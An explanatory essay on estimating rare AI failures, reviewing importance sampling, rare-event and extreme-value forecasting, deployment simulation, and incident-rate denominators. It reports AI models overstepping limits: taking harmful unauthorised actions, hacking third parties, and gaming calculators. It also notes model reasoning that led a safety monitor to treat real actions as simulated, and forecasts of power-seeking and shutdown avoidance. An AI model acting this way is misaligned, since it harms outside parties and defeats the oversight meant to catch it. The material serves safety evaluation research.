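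Anthropic has since built such a test. In a simulated exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are far higher than the 6 in 141,006 runs found in the original records. The failure seems to have been rare in those records largely because the situation was rare, since Mythos 5 failed in most runs when put in a similar one. At a failure rate of 82%, three runs would have had about a 99% chance of revealing the problem. OpenAI or Anthropic could need hundreds of thousands of ordinary tests to find a failure that a few well-chosen tests would reveal.

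The 82% is probably too high as an estimate of behaviour in a fixed setting, because the automated auditor that runs the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in real use.

A suitable test might have changed Anthropic's decision about which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company had trained two versions, one of which practised on early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the version trained without those exercises much more usable. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises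 a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on a broader set of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As with GPT-4o, the evidence about safety was much weaker than the evidence about what users would like, partly because nobody had built a suitable test.

Even if tests had scored this class of failure, they would still have needed a good judge to detect it. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

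### What can individual cases establish?

A single case is enough to show that a gap in testing exists. The April 2025 case showed that OpenAI's release tests could miss a serious change in behaviour. But cases like these are poor evidence of how many other gaps there are.

Some failures come to light only because somebody looks for them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its first report had not noticed the intrusions. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it while gathering records for an outside investigation. Constantin notes that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, so it could easily have missed quieter failures.

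Counting published cases can also make the most candid companies look the worst, because a company that searches its records and publishes the results will have more known incidents than one that does neither. METR (2026), the independent evaluation group that Anthropic has asked to investigate its incidents, reported in August that an initial scan of METR's own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring about METR's evaluations, but Anthropic's initial scan had missed an incident.

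Anthropic's second search gives a better idea of frequency because we know how many transcripts it covered. Software searched about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others. The search covered only models reaching the internet, so it doesn't measure how often Claude misleads a user or gives bad medical advice.

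The incidents are also not independent, because the same outside partner built all four of Anthropic's evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supply-chain problem and links breaches at three AI companies to one vendor. On that view, the seven runs are closer to one mistake in setting up tests than to seven separate warnings about AI models.

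A vendor's mistake explains why the models had internet access, but not what they did with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. In the simulated exercises, models also differed greatly from one another in the same setting, which a vendor's mistake can't explain.

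Even a well-documented case can mislead. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped by itself. It then replayed that run many times from the point where the model had stopped, and the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of the replays. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

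Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers were right about GPT-4o, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Their unease was a strong reason to wait if they seldom feel it, but weak evidence of a problem if they feel it about most updates. Companies could learn how well testers' doubts predict problems by recording those doubts before every release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

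## How can a failure too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator needs to send that prompt about 30,000 times to be 95% sure of seeing the failure at least once. Evaluators can use far fewer tries if they make the failure happen more often in a way that lets them calculate the true rate. Most of these methods estimate the query risk of one prompt at a time, meaning how often the model fails when it is sent that prompt repeatedly.

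### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, an old statistical technique, the evaluator makes an altered version of the model that fails more often, draws answers from it, and weights each failure by how likely the original model was to produce the same answer.

An evaluator can calculate the weights exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The evaluator can therefore calculate how likely the original model was to write an answer that the altered model wrote. If the original would write it with probability 0.00002 and the altered model with probability 0.02, its weight is the ratio of the two, 0.001.

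For *k* answers drawn from the altered model, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × sum over the answers of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* under the original model and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered one. The judge sets *h*(*x*) to 1 if *x* is a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the altered model fails in 10% of draws and each failure has a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate for the original model is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 draws, the altered model would produce about 50 failures, while the original would produce 0.05 on average. The estimate from those 500 draws would have a typical error of about 13%. Sampling directly from the original would take roughly 550,000 draws to be as accurate.

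The method works because the altered model produces each bad answer *q*/*p* times as often as the original does, and the weight cancels that factor. The estimate is right on average however the evaluator altered the model, as long as the altered version can produce every failing answer that the original can. Even then, the estimate from a single run can be far off.

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tried this on language models and called it "low probability estimation". ARC imagined a "catastrophe detector", a program that flags when a model's proposed action would cause large-scale harm, and wanted to estimate how often it would go off. One of ARC's concerns was that a model might behave well in training and misbehave only once people were using it. If developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they could also train the model to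 lower it.

ARC's experiments were far more modest, using models with one, two or four layers. A model's output counted as a failure if its top choice for the next token was one particular token. The researchers varied only the prompt, picking each token independently, so the prompts were mostly gibberish. The true probabilities of failure ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and each method had enough computing power for about 65,000 runs of the model. Two forms of importance sampling did best. ARC acknowledged that a simple filter could block any single unwanted token, and that the failures people worry about involve long answers or actions in the world.

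### Importance sampling on harmful answers

Angell and colleagues applied the technique to whole answers and checked it against their brute-force experiment, which had 10,000 answers to each harmful request. They made the altered models by steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes and needs no retraining. For harmful requests, they partly suppressed the pattern of activity associated with refusal.

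The model must be altered enough to produce failures, but not so much that it writes answers the original would almost never write, because then the importance weights vary wildly. To strike this balance, Angell and colleagues tuned three settings: the strength of the steering, how much of the original model's probabilities to blend in, and the point in the answer where the original model takes over. After that point, both models give every token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then used the same altered model for all the requests.

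They tested the method on the same five open-weight models and 313 requests as before. Estimates from 1,000 draws generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. They report that the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also measured sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two of the models, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. The savings were larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions.

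A 10- to 20-fold saving is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold saving in the simple example. This is probably mainly because real weights are very unequal, so a few answers dominate the estimate.

Because the estimates take little compute, they also make it practical to compare different wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without tricks to bypass refusals. Rewording alone often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For 100 requests, they then picked the paraphrase with the highest estimate and sampled 100 answers directly. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these paraphrases, compared with 11% of the original wordings. This may be the method's most useful result for a safety team, because it holds even if the individual probabilities are somewhat wrong.

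### Where the estimate breaks down

Brute-force sampling is least reliable as a check for the rarest failures. With 10,000 answers, the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is 1 in 10,000, based on a single harmful answer, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out of this comparison the requests for which brute force found no harmful answers, so it can't show whether their method overestimates the risk for those requests. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated Phi-4's risk at 5 in a trillion. No feasible amount of direct sampling could check that estimate, so it is safer to read it as "very rare".

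A more serious problem arises when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers. Half of those answers give the instructions outright, and half put them in a short story. The altered model gives them outright in 10% of its answers but writes the story only once in 100,000 answers.

An evaluator who draws 500 answers will see about 50 outright failures, each with a weight of 0.0005, and has a 99.5% chance of seeing no story. In that case the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate, and nothing in the sample looks wrong. In the other 0.5% of runs, one story appears, and its weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100. The average over many runs equals the true rate, but an evaluator usually does only one run.

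Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They warn that the usual check of how evenly the weights are spread can't detect it, because the missing failures have no weights. Long answers can also make the weights extreme, because each weight is a product with one factor per token. If one model's probability is 5% higher than the other's at every token, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is about 11 after 50 tokens and about 40 billion after 500.

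Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers to work out how to steer and tune the model, but for a very rare failure there may be no examples. Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model towards a proxy for the failure, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the proxy could be issuing a delete command. Including harmless deletions in the proxy does little harm, since the judge will discard them. But if the proxy leaves out some route to the failure, the altered model will probably miss that route too.

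The researchers tested this on 319 events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether a given word appears in the next 50 tokens. The original model assigns a probability to every word at every step, so they could add up a word's chances over ordinary text without waiting for it to appear. The events had probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, and the tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2.

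For single words that GPT-2 produced between once in 10 million and once in 100 million continuations, the method needed less than 1/800 as much computing as direct sampling, even counting training. With only 128 draws, 95% of the estimates for the rarest words typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, which is coarse but enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. For more common events, training takes more computing than it saves. The method used more than twice as much computing as direct sampling to estimate how often three particular words appeared in order, which happened about once in 10,000 continuations.

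In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had less success with the steering method, which they ran on Llama-8B with 1,024 samples. Averaged over five runs, the estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and 129% for illegal goods.

The model failed on the disinformation request in about 2.6% of direct answers. At that rate, 1,024 direct samples would have a typical relative error of about 19%, so there was little need for a special method. The altered model failed in only 2.3% of its draws, slightly less often than the original. It had probably been steered too gently to help. The retest shows how much the results depend on tuning, but it provides little evidence about how a well-tuned version would do on rarer failures.

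### Reaching a rare failure in steps

An evaluator can also estimate how often a rare failure occurs from a sequence of less rare events, without altering the model. For example, to learn how often answers run past 20,000 tokens, the evaluator can find the length that a tenth of answers exceed, then the length that a tenth of those exceed, and so on until reaching 20,000.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, call their version of this RareTrap. It works as follows:

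1. Generate 1,000 random prompts, send them to the model and score the answers, for example by length.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores, and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target.

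The probability of the target is then a product:

P(target) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(target, given the last level)

With three steps of 0.1 and a final share of 0.4, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000. One of the real runs gave almost the same estimate, 0.00041. In that run, Eshra and colleagues scored how repetitive Qwen3-14B's answers were on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.99 as the target and thresholds of 0.38, 0.57 and 0.65 along the way. The run used 3,700 answers in total, and the last set in the chain contained about 410 failures. Testing 3,700 answers directly would have produced one or two on average.

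These probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts. RareTrap draws random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model, so the prompts are unlikely to resemble what users type. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts it received, which users would have noticed if it happened with normal questions. The estimates also depend heavily on the small model. Swapping one for another changed the estimated rate of extreme repetition in Qwen3.8-27B from about 5% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues say their figures let people compare models on common ground but don't estimate how often the failures occur in real use.

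RareTrap needs only prompts and answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. At high reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 3,000 of the artificial prompts, and GPT-5.4 did so on about 1 in 76. However, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so Claude's rate reflects the filter as well as the model.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They make no claims about its accuracy for much rarer failures. Errors can build up along the chain. If each of the four factors in the example were 20% too low, the product would be 59% too low.

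The two behaviours tested, overlong and repetitive answers, are also unusually easy to score, because a program can count tokens and repeated phrases without judging harm. Both also vary by degree, which the method relies on. An answer of 10,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, but deleting a customer database is all-or-nothing, and an agent may show no sign of getting closer to doing it. An evaluator could have a model rate the danger of each answer, but the chain would then move towards answers that the model rates as dangerous, even if they aren't.

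Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea within a single answer. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, starts many answers at once and pauses every few tokens to sort them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies those that seem most likely to fail and thins out the rest, adjusting the weights so that the total stays the same. For example, a partial answer with a weight of 0.01 might become ten copies with weights of 0.001 each. Every token comes from the original model, so the method avoids the errors that a long product of ratios can introduce.

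In Liu and colleagues' main test, a small model continued a children's story, and the failure was a toxic continuation, which happened about once in 80,000 tries. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. The paper reports average errors of 1% and 4% for two of these versions, but the reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it has a typical error of 28% itself. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the rate being estimated.

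Weighted Ensemble is more accurate than steering when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues loosened their definition of toxicity after sampling and calculated the new rate from the old samples. At the loosest setting, Weighted Ensemble's estimates were within about 14% of the reference rate, while the steering method's were less than half of it. The steered model had been tuned to produce one kind of failure and had seldom produced the kinds that the looser definition added. Safety definitions change often, so an evaluator who relies on steering should expect to sample again each time.

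The most ambitious claims about rarity come from a method borrowed from statistical physics. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take a finished text, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite everything after it. They accept or reject the new version, with a bias towards extreme scores. After many rounds at different strengths of bias, they combine the results and correct for the bias.

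*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* examines how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. It scores the text with a standard readability formula based on the length of words and sentences. Many of the extreme texts were nonsense, including a story about a character called Trurururu in which "ru" repeats for dozens of syllables. According to a lay summary of the paper for the ICML machine learning conference, 8 million generations were enough to study texts estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion.

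Nobody has confirmed rates that low. Dorman and colleagues found that estimates for the most extreme texts might change substantially with longer runs, though they were probably of the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it was accurate for moderately rare ones but produced no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small rewrites, which make it hard to reach a failure unlike any text the method has already produced. How rare a failure the method can find therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of failure.

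### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Sometimes no search will find a failure even though its probability is easy to estimate. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but one can treat the codes as random and calculate how often the chosen one should occur. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password could pose much the same problem.

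ARC also tested methods that fit a statistical curve to a model's internal activity and estimate the failure's probability from the far end of the curve. These methods did worse than importance sampling in ARC's experiments but better than direct sampling. They can produce an estimate even when nobody can produce a single failure, but its accuracy depends on the assumption about the curve's shape.

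In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model, in varying proportions, with a version of it that seldom refuses. They test how often each blend complies with a harmful request, using blends that comply often enough to measure. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rises, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

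Suppose blends containing 60%, 70% and 80% of the original comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. On a log scale, a straight line through these rates predicts 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for the original. If the true curve bends between 80% and 100%, these measurements would not show it. Pernice and Aranguri say the straight line is an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings.

The "30×" in their title comes from a test of how well each method could tell two groups of requests apart. The model, Qwen 3 4B, had refused all of these requests 100 times out of 100. In 100,000 tries, it complied at least once with each request in the first group and never with any in the second. Their method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. But this only tests whether the method ranks riskier requests above safer ones, so it would score just as well if all its estimates were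 ten times too low.

They also report beating importance sampling by a wide margin, but the importance sampling in that comparison drew from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found so important. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a 30-fold saving is better than a 10- to 20-fold one. The approach is still promising for separating requests that need a closer look from those that are probably fine, and it could work with any pass-or-fail test, including a long conversation.

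| Work | What the method needs | What the researchers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights and examples of the failure | Harmful answers, sycophancy, hallucination | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights and a proxy to train on | Chosen words, profanity | Over 800 times less computing for very rare words |
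| Liu and colleagues | The model's internal activity and a graded score | Toxic stories, harmful answers | About half the samples of direct sampling on one toxic-story prompt |
| Eshra and colleagues | Only prompts and answers, with a graded score | Overlong and repetitive answers | Rates down to about 2 in 10,000, on artificial prompts |
| Dorman and colleagues | Full answers and a graded score | Hard-to-read and improbable stories | Much lower rates than direct sampling can reach, but unconfirmed |
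| Pernice and Aranguri | A less safe version of the model | Harmful requests | Up to 30 times fewer answers to sort requests by risk |

### What the judge and the examples decide

The judge's mistakes affect these estimates, just as they affect direct sampling. In the example with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge that also flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise the estimate to about 11 in 10,000.

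Importance sampling makes some of the judge's mistakes easier to catch. Direct sampling might give a human reviewer no flagged answers to check, but 500 draws from the altered model give about 50, and the reviewer can start with those that have the largest importance weights. This review removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch failures that the judge missed, which are among the other roughly 450 answers.

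The altered model also has to fail in the way the evaluator cares about. Weakening refusals produces more compliance with harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect it to produce more of the reckless reasoning behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. To study that reasoning, an evaluator would need examples of it to steer towards, a judge that can detect it, and prompts that put the model in a situation where it could occur.

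An estimate of how often a model is sycophantic depends on what the judge counts as sycophancy. Angell and colleagues steered the models using answers that a judge model had rated as sycophantic, then used a judge model to count the failures. In one test question, a user said nine-to-five working hours were outdated and asked whether the model agreed. Llama-3.1-8B replied that many people share this opinion and that the limits of such schedules have become increasingly apparent. The judge counted this as sycophancy, though many readers would call it a fair answer to a question of opinion. Importance sampling can estimate how often the model writes such answers, even if it does so only once in 10,000 tries, but it can't determine whether they are failures.

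## Can test results be extended to the scale of real use?

The methods in the previous section mostly estimate how often a model fails on one known prompt. After release, people send a model billions of prompts that nobody tested, and a few of those prompts may be far riskier than anything in the test set.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst prompts in real use will be. They measure the query risk of every prompt in a test set and use the ten highest values to estimate how fast the highest value rises as the number of prompts grows. They then extend that trend to the number of prompts they expect in real use.

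Engineers who plan flood defences face a similar problem. They may need to estimate the worst flood in 500 years from 50 years of river records. Average years help little, so they look at how the highest floods on record are spaced. Statisticians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three standard shapes, much as the distribution of averages tends towards the bell curve. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, because its upper end becomes a straight line on a suitably scaled graph.

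To draw that graph, they convert each query risk *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher risk gives a higher score. Among the highest scores, the Gumbel shape implies that

ln(share of prompts scoring at least this high) = *a* × score + *b*

They find *a* and *b* by fitting a line through the ten highest scores. The riskiest of *n* prompts sits roughly where the share is 1/*n*, so

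score of the riskiest of *n* prompts = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the tenth riskiest once in a million. A line through just these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.52 and gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Query risk of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
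| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

If the evaluator had sent each of the 1,000 prompts once, the model would almost certainly have looked safe. But among 100,000 similar prompts, the worst one should succeed about once in 60 tries.

The forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the riskiest test prompt had succeeded once in 30,000 tries instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 310. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test set.

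### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract instructions. The researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, because this takes only a single run of the model.

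The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been off by factors in the thousands. Many of these were for probabilities so close to zero that the error would make no practical difference. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, and 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

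The researchers also forecast how many prompts would exceed a chosen level of risk when few or none in the test set did. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell-curve method was off by a factor of at least 2,000. These forecasts depend far more on the slope at the very top of the range than on the average prompt.

One fixed sentence is a weak proxy for dangerous help, because a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. Counting key terms is a better proxy, but it doesn't measure harm, because an answer can contain the term and still be useless.

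To test forecasts of misaligned actions, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying data out of a company's systems. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test set has led the model to prefer the bad option. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, which is a smaller advantage. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent with real tools.

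Small risks can add up over many prompts. If 500,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk for up to 500,000 prompts. When they started from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 20.

The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. The researchers argue that this needs only a little more extrapolation on the graph, but a line that is straight over the first three powers of ten could bend over the next three. In one set of tests, their forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

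### When future prompts differ from the test prompts

The forecast also depends on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues drew both from one pool and did not test what happens when the sources differ.

Attackers who learn from each refusal violate this assumption. A forecast from the first round of PRISM Eval's adaptive attacks could have accurately predicted what would happen if attackers sent more first-round prompts, without helping to predict the fifth round, by which time most of the prompts worked.

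New uses cause the same trouble without any attacker. If a company connects its chatbot to customers' email, the bot will start reading messages that contain hidden instructions, and none of the old test prompts resemble them. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial, then updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. That should work reasonably well when use changes slowly, but probably less well in the first days after a company adds a new tool, when the company has the least data.

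### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test new models on past conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. They take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply. Automated judges with fixed instructions count 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replies, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast for real use. After release, the same judges count the same behaviours in real conversations.

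The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. This table compares some forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with the observed rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
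| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The simulation also correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half and a comparison was possible. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13.

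The simulation forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 about as well as a much simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Rates changed by at least half for 11 behaviours, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of these, but a developer can't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much. The simulation therefore seems more useful as a warning of large changes than as a precise measurement. OpenAI revised the forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

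The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the test setup and the real product. When the researchers set those differences aside, leaving only the change in conversations, the largest error for any behaviour was about a factor of 2.5.

Such differences are hard to avoid when a model uses tools, because web pages and files change, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, a judge could no longer tell real sessions from simulated ones.

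Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the ordinary evaluations.

The method is much weaker for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, much as importance sampling does, but they leave this to future work.

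Failures that nobody has named are even harder to find. For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that their search catches any kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the same kind of search, run on simulated conversations, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but this is only one success, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

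Like Jones and colleagues' forecasts, the simulation relies on future conversations resembling past ones. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is mildly reassuring for ordinary chat. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts without access to a company's records. The result doesn't extend to agents, whose work is very different from these chats.

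### Incidents without a denominator

Once people use a system, evaluators can count real failures, but to calculate a failure rate they also need to know how many times the failure could have occurred. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reports of AI harm double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using them twice as much, reporting more of the failures, or getting better at spotting them.

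Even a hospital that records everything has to choose what to divide by when it calculates a failure rate. Suppose AI tools contributed to 20 injuries in a year. That year, the tools produced a million outputs, clinicians responded to 50,000 of them, and 10,000 patient visits involved a tool. The failure rate is 0.002% per output, 0.04% per decision or 0.2% per visit. As Santoro points out, most hospital record systems don't mark which decisions involved AI, so the rate per decision is usually unavailable.

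*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked how well press coverage tracks real failures. It compared driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California's motor vehicle department. From 2019 to early 2025, the two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement, and allowing for late reports barely improved the match. Companies reported at least one collision every month, but the database had no incidents in 54% of months.

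California also records the miles driven. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the rate per mile appeared to fall. The fall could easily be due to chance, but nobody could have calculated the rate without the mileage.

Nobody knows how many times deepfake tools have been used, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of stars that users had given eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for this and for public interest, they dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the unadjusted count surged. The date held up when they varied their assumptions. However, a star shows only that someone bookmarked a program, not how many fakes they made with it, and one person can make thousands.

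Chatbot companies can estimate failure rates better than the public can, because they know how many conversations they handle. Someone who read about Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents in the news would not have known whether to divide four by thousands or billions to get a rate.

### What can the mileage of driverless cars show?

Driving is the area of AI where counting works best. Regulators require companies to report crashes, fleets record their mileage, and there are decades of data on human drivers.

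In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The 3/*n* rule gives the same answer, since 3 deaths in 275 million miles is about 1.09 per 100 million, roughly the US rate at the time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so the target today would be between 214 and 273 million miles. These figures assume no deaths, and one death would raise RAND's 275 million to about 435 million.

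Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter and probably passed 275 million in early July. The next table shows crash counts estimated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The last row applies the national fatality rate to the same mileage.

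| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Can the data separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | Yes |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | Yes for the whole fleet, but not for every city |
| Death alone | No separate figure in the main comparison | about 3 to 4 | Barely, even with a perfect record |

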